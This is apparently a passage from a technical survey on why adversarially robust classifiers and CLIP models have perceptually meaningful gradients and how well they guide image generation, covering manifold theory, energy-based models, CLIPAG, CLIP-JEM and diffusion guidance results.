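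Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet classifier with noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and changed images by following its gradient, estimated at each step from 20 noisy copies of the image. The images took on features of the target category, much like those from an adversarially trained network, but they often lacked overall coherence. For example, an image of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. This is unsurprising, because more dishes can be stronger evidence for "solar dish" and nothing in the classifier's task requires exactly one. With more noise ($\sigma = 1$), the procedure tended to paint a single object, and with less ($\sigma = 0.25$), it scattered parts of the object over the picture.

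*Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) extended the finding to networks that assign a category to every pixel. Sandoval-Segura cut a 100-by-100-pixel hole into photographs and changed the missing pixels until the network's output matched the correct map of categories. With an ordinary network, the hole filled with fine, high-frequency patterns. With two adversarially trained networks, it usually filled with plausible colours and shapes, including a rudder for an aircraft. These networks did badly on faces, and one produced a good right headlight for a car but not a matching left one.

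Sandoval-Segura expected per-pixel labels to give better gradients than one label per image, but his pictures were less realistic than those of Santurkar and colleagues. Short training is a likely reason, since he could train one network for only nine epochs and the other for only three. The three-epoch network labelled 82.0% of pixels correctly, but its average overlap with the true regions was only 6.8%, against 60.5% for the ordinary network. Large background areas inflate overlap much less than they inflate pixel accuracy. Putting a robust ImageNet network inside an otherwise ordinary segmentation network helped a little but did not produce good pictures.

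### Gradients that stay near natural images

*MAGIC* (2022), which uses a mildly robust classifier to make images, describes two earlier conjectures about why robustness has this effect. One is that adversarial training makes a network learn higher-level features. This fits the finding that ordinary classifiers rely partly on patterns that people cannot see. The other is that adversarial training keeps gradients close to the set of natural images.

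Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) developed the second conjecture into a theory in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They assume that natural images fill only a thin surface, a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. A few kinds of small change to a photograph, such as darkening an animal's fur, produce another natural image on the surface. Most changes, such as adding grain, lead off the surface. One can therefore split any input gradient into a part along the surface, $\nabla^{\text{on}} f$, and a part pointing off it.

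Their first theorem links this split to robustness. For very small random noise $u$, with $u_{\text{off}}$ the part of the noise that points off the surface,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\big]} = \frac{\lVert\nabla f-\nabla^{\text{on}}f\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2}.$$

The left side measures how much of the network's sensitivity comes from unnatural changes, and the right side measures how much of its gradient points off the surface. So if a network barely reacts to unnatural changes, its gradient must point almost entirely towards other natural images.

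A two-pixel example shows how adversarial training could cause this. Let every cat be the image $(1,0)$ and every dog $(-1,0)$. The classifier computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and outputs "cat" if the result is positive. In ordinary training, the error doesn't depend on $w_2$ because $x_2$ is always zero, so gradient descent leaves $w_2$ at its random initial value. If training ends with $w=(3,4)$, the classifier is right on every image, but 64% of the squared length of its gradient lies along the second pixel, which never varies in natural images. Following this gradient mostly changes that pixel, the equivalent of adding grain.

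An attacker with Euclidean radius $\varepsilon$ can lower the score of the correct answer by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$, so the training error for either animal becomes

$$\log\Big(1+e^{-w_1+\varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}}\Big).$$

Now $w_2$ only does harm, so training drives it to zero. The distance from each image to the point where the answer flips grows from 0.6 to 1, and the gradient points straight from dog to cat. Ordinary training leaves this off-surface part of the gradient undetermined. Shifting all the logits by the same amount, by contrast, does not change the gradient of the log-probability. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses the logit argument to explain why robust gradients resist manipulation, but the off-surface part of the gradient is a better explanation.

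The push on $w_2$ is proportional to the radius $\varepsilon$, so a tiny radius shrinks $w_2$ slowly, and a network may finish training with much of it left. If $\varepsilon$ is greater than 1, the attacker can turn a cat into a dog along the surface itself. The error is then smallest when $w_1=0$, and the classifier can only guess.

Srinivas and colleagues found a similar sequence in real networks. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including adversarial training, randomized smoothing and a penalty on the size of the gradient, each at many strengths. They estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and measured how much each classifier's output changed when they perturbed images along the surface and off it. The results fell into three regimes.

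| Regime | Sensitivity to unnatural changes | Sensitivity to natural changes | Accuracy | Gradients look meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | high | high | high | no |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | low | still high | high | yes |
| Excessive robustness | low | falling | falls steeply | less and less |

"Bayes-aligned" refers to the best possible classifier, one that knows the true probability of every image in each category. Srinivas and colleagues prove that its gradients lie on the signal manifold, a narrower surface within the surface of natural images. For example, if backgrounds are unrelated to whether an animal is a cat or a dog, the ideal classifier's gradient does not change the background. To test this on real networks, they added the letter "A" as an irrelevant element to pictures of handwritten digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter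 than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for a robust network.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the theory. They prove that robustness to unnatural changes and on-surface gradients go together, but they have only an informal argument and experiments to show that robust training produces this kind of robustness. The two-pixel example works because the classifier is linear and the surface is flat.

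The explanation has nevertheless become a working assumption. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) cites it as the reason for using adversarially trained networks to find realistic changes that would alter a classifier's answer.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers evidence against a strong version of the claim. It compares the main directions in which natural images vary with the main directions of variation among all the images that a network confidently assigns to a category. The two sets of directions matched at chance level for ordinary networks and only slightly better for the most robust ones. The two findings are compatible, because one concerns the gradient at natural images and the other concerns every image the network confidently assigns to the category. But together they suggest that even a very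 robust classifier confidently assigns a vast number of unnatural images to its categories. A search that starts near a photograph may follow sensible gradients, but a long, unrestricted search could still end at one of these unnatural images.

### Classifiers as energy-based models

A different explanation treats the classifier as a rough generator. Grathwohl and colleagues proposed in 2019 that one can read the logits $f_y(x)$ of any classifier as unnormalized probabilities of image and label together:

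$$p(x,y) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}}{Z}.$$

Here $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $E(x) = -\log\sum_y e^{f_y(x)}$ is the energy of the image. Low energy means high probability. Under this reading, $\log p(x \mid y)$ equals $f_y(x)$ plus a constant for each category, so raising the logit for "cat" moves the image towards more probable cats. If the probabilities were right, the gradient would have to look meaningful.

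Training an energy-based model lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images to which the model assigns high probability. It finds these high-probability images by following the model's gradient from some starting point. Adversarial training is similar, since an attack follows the network's gradient to an image that the network misclassifies, and training then corrects the mistake. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) uses this parallel to explain why adversarially trained classifiers can generate images.

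The parallel is incomplete, because adding the same amount to every logit changes an image's energy but not the classification error. Plain adversarial training therefore determines neither the energy nor the image's probability, which depends on it. If a robust classifier's energy does resemble the probability of natural images, this must be partly due to the network's design or how training proceeds.

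Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, add the missing part. Besides adversarial training on the labels, their network learns to tell real images from contrastive ones:

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\big[\log\sigma(-E(x))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{contrastive}}\big[\log\big(1-\sigma(-E(x))\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. To make a contrastive image, they start from an unrelated picture and follow the gradient to lower energy. The method builds on Yin, Li and Rohde, who used the same kind of training in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training* (2022) without a classifier.

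This fixes a serious practical problem, because Grathwohl and colleagues trained their model with noisy gradient steps, a method known to be unstable. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, repeated their experiment on CIFAR-10 and got nearly the same accuracy, 92.88% compared with the original 92.90%. The FID was worse, at 44.46 compared with 38.40, and all four training runs collapsed after 115 epochs or more. Knopov reports an FID of about 9 for the method of Yin and colleagues on the same dataset.

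On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, Yin and colleagues report that their largest network makes better images than ADM-G, the classifier-guided diffusion model of Dhariwal and Nichol, and matches a newer generator, VAR-d16. This is much better than the FID of 36.0 in 2019. But the improvement came from training the classifier to generate, so it does not show that robustness alone is enough. Yin and colleagues also note that the ideal solution of their objective has the same energy for every natural image. Such an energy can separate natural images from unnatural ones, but it cannot rank natural images by how typical they are.

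### How researchers measure the alignment

Most of the evidence comes from researchers looking at pictures themselves. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, warned that claims about robust networks and human perception rested mostly on visualizations and had not been studied in depth. Ganz, Kawar and Elad still wrote in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2023) that no quantitative measure of perceptual alignment existed. They judged a classifier by running a large attack towards a chosen category and checking whether the result looked like that category.

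The risk of cherry-picked examples varies between studies. Santurkar and colleagues emphasize that they chose their images at random, and Kaur and colleagues chose many of theirs that way. Sandoval-Segura picked the car for his headlight test by hand, although that test exposed a weakness. In all of these studies, the contrast with ordinary networks is so large that selection is unlikely to explain it. Choosing a scorer, however, would require comparing the gradients of robust networks with each other, which is much harder to do by eye.

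The name also covers two different properties. A gradient can look like the object when plotted, or following it for many steps can produce a picture of the object. The second property is more relevant to optimizing images, but the first is easier to measure.

Srinivas and colleagues computed the direction in which a diffusion model would change an image to make it more probable, and used the similarity measure LPIPS to compare it with the classifier's gradient. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked at a moderate level and then declined. Classifiers trained on a 64-pixel version of ImageNet showed the same pattern. This measure is reproducible but indirect. LPIPS agrees well with people about ordinary images, but a plot of a gradient is not an ordinary image. Srinivas and colleagues also acknowledge that the diffusion model only approximates the ideal classifier they wanted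 to compare against.

### Do meaningful gradients make a classifier robust?

Ganz and colleagues tested the reverse of the usual claim. They trained classifiers to have meaningful gradients, without showing them any attacked images, and then measured robustness. Their training objective was

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{CE}}(f(x),y) + \lambda\sum_{k}\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x f_k(x),\, g(x,k)\big)\Big),$$

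where the first term is the usual classification error and $g(x,k)$ is a target direction that should make image $x$ look more like category $k$. The cosine compares directions only, so the penalty does not directly limit the gradient's size.

Nobody knows the correct target directions, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three point from the image towards an arbitrary training image from the category, the average of all the category's images, or the category's image that is most similar in pixel terms. The fourth is the direction in which a diffusion model would change the image when given the category, minus the direction in which it would change the image without it. They then attacked the classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 still classified correctly.

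| Training | No attack | Attack with Euclidean radius 0.5 | Attack changing each value by up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Aligned with one image per category | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned with the category average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned with the most similar image | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned with a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
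| Adversarial training, Euclidean radius 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 per value | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Training for aligned gradients made the classifiers much more robust, though usually less so than adversarial training against the same kind of attack. It did better in two settings where adversarial training is known to struggle. With a vision transformer, another network design, training on the diffusion model's directions gave 61.02% accuracy under the Euclidean attack, against 42.99% for the better of the two adversarially trained networks. On STL, a dataset with only 5,000 training images, it gave 65.96%, against 46.33% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the diffusion-based method was slightly behind, at 29.25% against 30.51%. Increasing the weight $\lambda$ made the gradients look more meaningful and the classifiers more robust.

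These results show that shaping a classifier's gradients can make it robust, but it is less certain that the gradients' meaning is the cause. Using one arbitrary photograph of a cat as the target for every image is a crude way to represent what makes something look like a cat, yet it raised accuracy under the Euclidean attack from 0% to nearly 47%. The first three targets all change slowly from one image to the next, so they may simply have taught the network a smoother function. Testing targets that change just as slowly but mean nothing to people, such as a fixed noise pattern for each category, could separate the two explanations.

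Gradients that look meaningful don't guarantee robustness. Sandoval-Segura describes a 2020 result by Aggarwal and colleagues, who adversarially trained networks against a weak attacker. The networks' gradients looked meaningful even though they had little or no robustness.

The two results differ less than they seem to. A gradient describes the network only near one image. Even if it points in a sensible direction there, it can point in a useless one a short distance away, where an attack with a larger radius will reach. Optimizing an image takes many steps, so the gradients have to stay meaningful along the whole path. Neither a plot of the gradient at a photograph nor accuracy under a small attack tests this.

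## Do robust classifiers and robust CLIP models guide generation better?

Guidance tests a scorer's gradients for longer, because the sampler follows them at every step from pure noise to the finished picture. Researchers have compared ordinary and robust models in this role since 2022, first with classifiers and then with CLIP. The robust model did better in nearly every comparison. Its advantage was large when the picture came almost entirely from the scorer's gradients and small when it came mostly from a trained generator.

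### A robust classifier in place of an ordinary one

Kawar and colleagues kept the diffusion model that Dhariwal and Nichol had trained on ImageNet and replaced only the classifier that guides it. They trained a new robust classifier because existing ones are made for clean photographs, and guidance needs one that works on noisy images. The new classifier has the same architecture as the original guide and takes images of 128 by 128 pixels. Each training step went as follows.

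1. Take a photograph, pick a random time $t$ and mix in the corresponding amount of noise to get $x_t$.
2. Attack $x_t$ by following the gradient that raises the classifier's error, for at most seven steps, without moving further than a Euclidean length of 0.5. Stop as soon as the classifier gives a wrong answer.
3. Update the weights so that the classifier gives the right label for the attacked image.

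Stopping the attack once it fools the classifier matters most early in training. At that stage the classifier already mislabels most noisy images, so the attack ends immediately and the classifier trains on unattacked images. As the classifier improves, fooling it takes more steps and the training examples get harder. Kawar and colleagues warn that full attacks on heavily noisy images could easily overwhelm the network in the early stages.

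The diffusion model already receives the category, and the classifier pushes the image further towards it. Kawar and colleagues generated 50,000 images with each kind of guidance, using 250 sampling steps. In the table below, precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones.

| Guidance | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
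| Ordinary classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Guidance with an ordinary classifier lowered FID by 2.94. A robust classifier lowered it by a further 0.12, adding about 4% to the gain from guidance. Kawar and colleagues do not report how much FID varies between training runs, so it is hard to tell whether such a small gap would appear again.

The two classifiers worked at different guidance scales. Kawar and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 for theirs and got the best results at 1, while Dhariwal and Nichol's own search had favoured 0.5 for the ordinary one. Giving each classifier its best setting is fair for FID. It makes the other two columns hard to read, though, because a larger scale raises precision and lowers recall with any classifier. Results at equal scales are easier to interpret:

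| Scale | Ordinary: precision | Ordinary: recall | Robust: precision | Robust: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

At every scale, the robust classifier equals or beats the ordinary one on both measures, so its lower recall in the first table comes from the larger scale, not from robustness. The advantage is modest. At a recall of 0.56, the robust classifier reached a precision of 0.82, while the ordinary one would reach about 0.785, judging by the midpoint between its results at scales 0.5 and 1. The difference is three or four more realistic images in every hundred.

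Kawar and colleagues count it in their favour that the best scale was 1, because guidance at that scale follows exactly from multiplying the two networks' probabilities. Their CIFAR-10 results weaken this argument, since both classifiers did best at 0.125. The gains were also tiny, with an FID of 7.67 without guidance, 7.62 with the ordinary classifier and 7.58 with the robust one. The robust classifier was ahead at all four scales, by 0.03 to 0.08, but it was the best of 15 versions trained with different attacks. At a scale of 0.25, those versions ranged from 7.60 to 7.67, and the ordinary classifier scored 7.65.

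### Does classifier guidance flatter FID?

FID may itself be unreliable for comparing classifiers. The Inception network behind it is an ImageNet classifier, and FID compares the means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ of that network's features for real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

Guidance follows the gradient of a classifier trained on the same photographs as the Inception network. Adversarial changes made for one network often work on others, so a pattern that raises the guiding classifier's score may also shift the Inception features. Suppose that one feature averages 1.0 in real photographs and 0.5 in unguided images, with the same spread in both. This difference adds 0.25 to FID. A pattern that raises the feature by 0.5 would remove that 0.25, even if the pattern were invisible.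 Ho and Salimans raised doubts about classifier guidance and FID because of this risk.

A later paper, *NatADiff* (2025), gives some reason to take the worry seriously. It uses classifier guidance to make adversarial images on purpose, with gradients from an ordinary ResNet-50. Sufficiently strong guidance made the attacks succeed much more often and probably reduced the variety of the images. The paper concludes that the process works by the same mechanism as standard classifier guidance.

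A robust classifier's gradients can also inflate a classifier-based metric, even if they do so less than a non-robust classifier's. Santurkar and colleagues generated images with a robust classifier alone and acknowledged that the resulting Inception Score was probably inflated. Kawar and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they argue that robust gradients cannot be regarded as adversarial to the metric because they show features people recognize.

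Human judgments avoid the problem. Kawar and colleagues picked 200 categories at random and made two images for each from the same starting noise, one guided by each classifier. Evaluators saw both images and the category name, and chose the more realistic and better-matching image or answered "Same". They preferred the robust classifier's image in 40.4% of the 5,018 answers and the ordinary classifier's in 32.4%. Excluding "Same" answers, the robust classifier's share was 55%.

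Counting pairs instead of individual answers makes the difference clearer. The robust classifier's image won a majority in 123 pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 63, with no winner in the other 14. If people had no preference, each classifier would win about 93 of the 186 decided pairs, give or take about 7. When an image needed at least about 80% of the votes from people who took a side, the robust classifier won 21.5% of the pairs, the ordinary one won 8.5%, and 70% had no winner. The published figures for a 60% threshold, 51.0%, 28.5% and 28.5%, add up to 108%. One of the 28.5% figures should probably be 20.5%, but the robust classifier leads either way.

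Part of the survey's preference for the robust classifier may reflect stronger guidance rather than robustness. The robust classifier's images were generated at a guidance scale of 1 and the ordinary classifier's at 0.5. A larger scale gives more typical images but less variety, and evaluators who see one image per category cannot notice the lost variety. Testing both classifiers at the same scale would have settled this. Kawar and colleagues also show what they call a handful of cases in which the ordinary classifier gave the better picture, mostly through better lighting, saturation and focus, but in their survey it did so in nearly a third of the pairs.

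The gains may be small partly because of how the comparison was set up. The ordinary classifier was trained on noisy images, and Kawar and colleagues note that such training already makes gradients somewhat more meaningful, though less than adversarial training does. The diffusion model also received the category in every experiment, which left the classifier little to add. Kawar and colleagues did not try a generator that does not receive the category, which would depend much more on its classifier and be a harder test.

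### CLIPAG, a robust version of CLIP

Kawar and colleagues named CLIP as a next step, since it can steer an image towards any text and not just a fixed list of categories. Ganz and Elad (2023), in *CLIPAG*, took this step by continuing the training of an existing CLIP model on attacked images:

$$\min_{\theta_I}\ \sum_{(x,c)}\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le 1.5}\ L\big(E_{\text{img}}(x+\delta),\,E_{\text{txt}}(c)\big).$$

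For each image $x$ with caption $c$, the attack uses five gradient steps to search for a small change $\delta$ to the image that pulls the two embeddings apart. Training then adjusts the image encoder's weights, $\theta_I$, to bring them back together. As in CLIP's original training, the network learns to match each image to its own caption among many others, here in batches of about 41,000 pairs. The text encoder stays frozen, which saves computation and gives the image encoder sensible, fixed targets.

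The radius of 1.5 corresponds to a change of about 1/255 in each of the 150,528 values of an image, which is smaller than is usual in robustness research. Ganz and Elad chose it because they wanted meaningful gradients rather than a CLIP that withstands attacks, and because harsher training could destroy much of what CLIP had learned. When plotted, the gradients of ordinary CLIP looked meaningless and showed a grid of blocks, because this version of the network processes images in square patches. Randomized smoothing reduced the blocks and improved the gradients somewhat, but CLIPAG's gradients matched the text best.

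Ganz and Elad then replaced CLIP with CLIPAG in three existing methods for generating or editing images, leaving the other settings unchanged. Their main test used CLIPDraw, which has no trained generator and draws by adjusting a set of curves to raise the CLIP score. To keep the drawings recognizable, CLIPDraw normally scores many randomly altered copies of the drawing at every step, a technique called augmentation.

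They made drawings for 100 prompts that ChatGPT wrote in the style of CLIPDraw's examples. An aesthetic predictor rated the drawings. They used two other CLIP models, ConvNext and ViT-H/14, to measure how well each drawing matched its prompt and to test whether the models could identify that prompt among the 100.

| Scorer | Augmentation | Aesthetic score | Higher aesthetic score of the two | CLIP score, ConvNext | Right prompt, ConvNext | CLIP score, ViT-H/14 | Right prompt, ViT-H/14 |
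|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no | 3.70 | 22% | 27.1 | 2% | 18.1 | 1% |
| CLIPAG | no | 3.98 | 78% | 32.1 | 19% | 26.3 | 32% |
| CLIP | yes | 4.14 | 34% | 35.4 | 31% | 31.6 | 70% |
| CLIPAG | yes | 4.31 | 66% | 36.0 | 52% | 32.0 | 72% |

Robustness showed its clearest benefit in these experiments when drawings were made without augmentation. The two judges could identify the prompt from ordinary CLIP's drawings no better than by chance, but they identified it from CLIPAG's drawings in 19% and 32% of cases.

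The table also shows that augmentation helped more than robustness. Ordinary CLIP with augmentation beat CLIPAG without it on the average aesthetic score and on all four measures of how well images matched the text. When both had augmentation, CLIPAG's lead depended on the judge. ConvNext picked the right prompt 52% of the time with CLIPAG and 31% with ordinary CLIP, but for ViT-H/14 the figures were 72% and 70%. The two techniques seem to fix much of the same problem, so the second one adds less.

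The percentages in the fourth column show how often the aesthetic predictor, which is built on CLIP, scored one drawing higher than the other. No people judged the drawings. Ganz and Elad argue that an ordinary CLIP model used as a judge should, if anything, favour pictures made with ordinary CLIP. That is plausible, and it makes their results more convincing than if the judge were robust.

The other two tests are weaker evidence. VQGAN+CLIP searches for a code that VQGAN, a trained network, turns into a picture with a high CLIP score. On 100 captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs, CLIPAG's pictures scored an average of 34.3 with the ViT-H/14 judge, and CLIP's scored 33.4. CLIPStyler changes the style of a photograph to fit a text, and trains a small extra network for each picture to keep the result natural. Ganz and Elad found that without that network, ordinary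 CLIP failed completely while CLIPAG still gave reasonable results, but they report this test only through example images.

They also made pictures with CLIPAG alone. The procedure starts from a blurry image of coloured blobs, picked from many candidates because it has the highest CLIP score for the text. It then takes 1,000 gradient steps on the pixels, using augmented copies at each step. On the same 100 captions, these pictures had an average judge score of 36.8, higher than either version of VQGAN+CLIP.

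CLIPAG had the highest CLIP score in the comparison, 34.7, but its images were less realistic. Its FID on 30,000 captions was 42.3, against 27.5 for the first DALL·E and 12.2 for GLIDE. Ganz and Elad attribute the poor FID to a tendency towards colourful, cartoon-like pictures. The procedure also sometimes wrote words from the caption into the image, such as "fiesta" or "tower". Large letters improve the match with the text, and changes of 1/255 per value are too small to hide them, so adversarial training doesn't teach the network to ignore them.

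### CLIP-JEM, trained on the images it overrates

Ganz and Elad took the need for augmentation as a sign that CLIPAG's gradients were still not informative enough. Their 2024 paper, *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP*, therefore introduced CLIP-JEM, which combines an adversarial loss like CLIPAG's, with the radius doubled to 3, and an energy loss that works in two stages. The energy of an image and its text is the negative of their CLIP score.

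1. Start from random pixels and follow the gradient of the CLIP score for a caption for 50 steps, with a little noise added to the image before each gradient. The result is an image that the network currently considers a good match, whether or not it looks like one.
2. Mix these generated images $\tilde{x}_j$ with the real images $x_j$, and train the network so that each caption $c_k$ matches its own real image better than any other image in the mix.

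For one caption, the energy loss is in essence

$$-\log\frac{e^{\tau\,\text{CLIP}(x_k,c_k)}}{\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{CLIP}(x_j,c_k)}+\sum_j e^{\tau\,\text{CLIP}(\tilde{x}_j,c_k)}},$$

where $\tau$ is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the real image scores higher and the generated ones score lower. Ganz and Elad gave it a tenth of the weight of the adversarial loss.

Adversarial training leaves false peaks far from any training image. CLIP-JEM's training addresses this by searching from random pixels, like the search that fooled CLIP about ten paintings, and lowering the score of whatever it finds. The search has to be repeated throughout training because lowering one false peak may leave another. Earlier energy-based models saved time by storing generated images and continuing from them later. That works when a dataset has ten categories, but captions almost never repeat, so Ganz and Elad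 used a faster optimizer to reach a usable image within 50 steps.

In short runs, the energy loss alone gave no meaningful images, and the adversarial loss alone gave meaningful but unrealistic ones, so both losses are necessary. Robust training evidently provides the gradients that make the search for overrated images productive.

CLIP-JEM generates images the same way it makes its training examples, starting from random pixels and taking 50 steps without augmentation. Ganz and Elad compared it on 30,000 MS-COCO captions with published results for other generators and with a version of CLIPAG trained the same way but without the energy loss. The first row here is CLIPAG without augmentation, which their results mark with a dagger. The sizes for CLIPAG and CLIP-JEM count only the image half of the network.

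| Generator | Parameters (millions) | Augmentation | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPAG, ConvNext Large | 200 | no | 82.0 | 30.3 |
| CLIPAG, ConvNext Large | 200 | yes | 47.6 | 33.4 |
| CLIP-JEM, ViT-B/32 | 88 | no | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNext Base | 88 | no | 34.8 | 31.6 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNext Large | 200 | no | 26.7 | 31.7 |
| CLIP-JEM, ConvNext XXL | 846 | no | 23.4 | 33.5 |
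| DALL·E | 12,000 | | 27.5 | |
| Latent diffusion, no guidance | 1,450 | | 23.3 | |
| Latent diffusion, with guidance | 1,450 | | 12.6 | |
| GLIDE | 6,000 | | 12.2 | |
| GigaGAN | 1,034 | | 9.1 | |

With the same network and no augmentation, the energy loss lowered FID from 82.0, the result with robustness alone, to 26.7. Augmentation narrowed the gap, but CLIPAG's FID was still about 21 points higher. Both versions of CLIPAG had adversarial training, so the improvement comes from teaching the network which images should not score highly.

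The type of network also made a big difference. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP-JEM had an FID of 68.3 and a visible grid in its pictures, while a ConvNext of the same size reached 34.8. The ViT-B/32 version got the highest CLIP score in the table, but that score was also computed with a ViT-B/32, so the two networks may share weaknesses. In the 2023 paper, CLIPAG had an FID of 42.3 with a ViT-B/32, but it used augmentation, 1,000 steps and a better starting image.

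The largest CLIP-JEM performs roughly as well as unguided latent diffusion, the design behind Stable Diffusion. It is well behind guided latent diffusion and GigaGAN, a generator from 2023. CLIP-JEM does better at following complicated prompts. On T2I-CompBench, its largest version averaged 0.400, compared with 0.368 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.414 for a method that adapts Stable Diffusion 2 to such prompts. Its advantage is in giving objects the right colours, shapes and textures. On spatial relations, such as one object standing to the left of another, it scored 0.084 against 0.134 for Stable Diffusion 2, because it inherits CLIP's weakness there. Ganz and Elad also acknowledge that its pictures for a single prompt look much alike.

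### Guiding a diffusion model with CLIP-JEM

For the question of guidance, the most relevant experiment is also the least thorough. Ganz and Elad took a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without any text or category and steered it with CLIP-JEM over 25 sampling steps. At each step they changed the estimate of the finished picture directly:

$$\hat{x}_0 \leftarrow \hat{x}_0 + s\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0}\,\text{CLIP}(\hat{x}_0,c).$$

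The gradient passes only through CLIP-JEM, so each step takes less compute than in the method of Bansal and colleagues, where it also passes through the diffusion model. The example pictures fit their texts, unlike the unguided pictures from the same starting noise. But the experiment did not test an ordinary CLIP in the same role, and it included no FID or human ratings. It shows that a robust CLIP can guide a diffusion model, as ordinary CLIP can, but not how much better it does so.

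The CLIP-JEM paper compared CLIP and CLIP-JEM in CLIPDraw and VQGAN+CLIP. Without augmentation, the drawings made with ordinary CLIP were hard to recognize, yet CLIP was highly confident that they showed the right thing. The drawings made with CLIP-JEM were recognizable, and about as good as those made with ordinary CLIP and augmentation. A robust CLIP can therefore avoid the extra computation of scoring many augmented copies. The evidence consists of example images, as it does for CLIPStyler.

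### A robust CLIP as a measuring instrument

Researchers also use the CLIP score to evaluate finished images, and a robust version has a measurable advantage there. Ganz and Elad tested this on TEdBench, a set of tasks in which a system edits a photograph according to a text. They scored how well three kinds of image matched the text: edits by Imagic (a strong editing method), the original photographs, and pure noise. A good measure should rank them in that order. They then attacked every image, changing each value by up to 2/255 to lower the scores of the good images and raise those of the bad ones.

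| Images | CLIP | CLIP, after attack | CLIP-JEM | CLIP-JEM, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by Imagic | 0.3031 | 0.2053 | 0.2016 | 0.1951 |
| Not edited | 0.2740 | 0.3547 | 0.1811 | 0.1866 |
| Noise | 0.2033 | 0.3037 | 0.0905 | 0.0959 |

After the attack, ordinary CLIP scored noise much higher than Imagic's edits. CLIP-JEM still ranked the images correctly, though its margin between edited and unedited photographs shrank from 0.0205 to 0.0085. The attack was about as strong as those used to train CLIP-JEM, so a stronger one might reverse its ranking too.

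In another test, Ganz and Elad mixed Imagic's pictures with increasing amounts of noise. Ordinary CLIP gave higher scores to the noisier versions up to a mixing weight of 0.45, while CLIP-JEM's scores fell as the noise increased. Srinivas and Fleuret saw a similar weakness in an ordinary classifier.

A scorer like CLIP-JEM could help detect reward hacking, since a generator that had exploited ordinary CLIP during training might score low on CLIP-JEM. Ganz and Elad did not try this. Their tests cover deliberate attacks and added noise, but an over-optimized generator may also produce oversaturated colours or repeated pictures, which such a scorer might not penalize.

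### Robust guides since 2025

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* instead uses a robust classifier to correct the generator's own errors. A trained flow-matching model generates imperfect images from noise. But running it backwards from a real photograph traces a path towards noise, and running it forwards from any point on that path recovers the photograph. Each stage of sampling therefore has two sets of half-finished images, those the model reaches from random noise and those on the paths of real photographs. The classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, and its gradient moves a half-finished image from the first set towards the second.

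The classifier's training combines ordinary classification, adversarial training and a gradient-alignment term. The alignment term adds a little more noise to a partly noised photograph and rewards the classifier if its gradient points back toward the image before that addition. Without adversarial training, additional corrections helped only inconsistently. Without the alignment term, the gradients were so small that additional corrections made no difference.

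The paper tests the method on CIFAR-10 with two flow-matching models, OT-CFM and I-CFM, which differ in how training pairs noise with photographs. It also tests a second kind of corrector, a score model, which learns to remove a small amount of noise from half-finished images. The table lists how many times sampling runs a network, with each classifier correction counted twice because it needs a gradient.

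| Corrector | Network runs | FID, OT-CFM | FID, I-CFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4.34 | 4.29 |
| None | 44 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| None | 52 | 3.59 | 3.60 |
| Robust classifier, used once | 42 | 3.57 | 3.77 |
| Robust classifier, used five times | 50 | 3.47 | 3.62 |
| Score model, used once | 41 | 3.45 | 3.47 |
| Score model, used three times | 43 | 3.38 | 3.39 |

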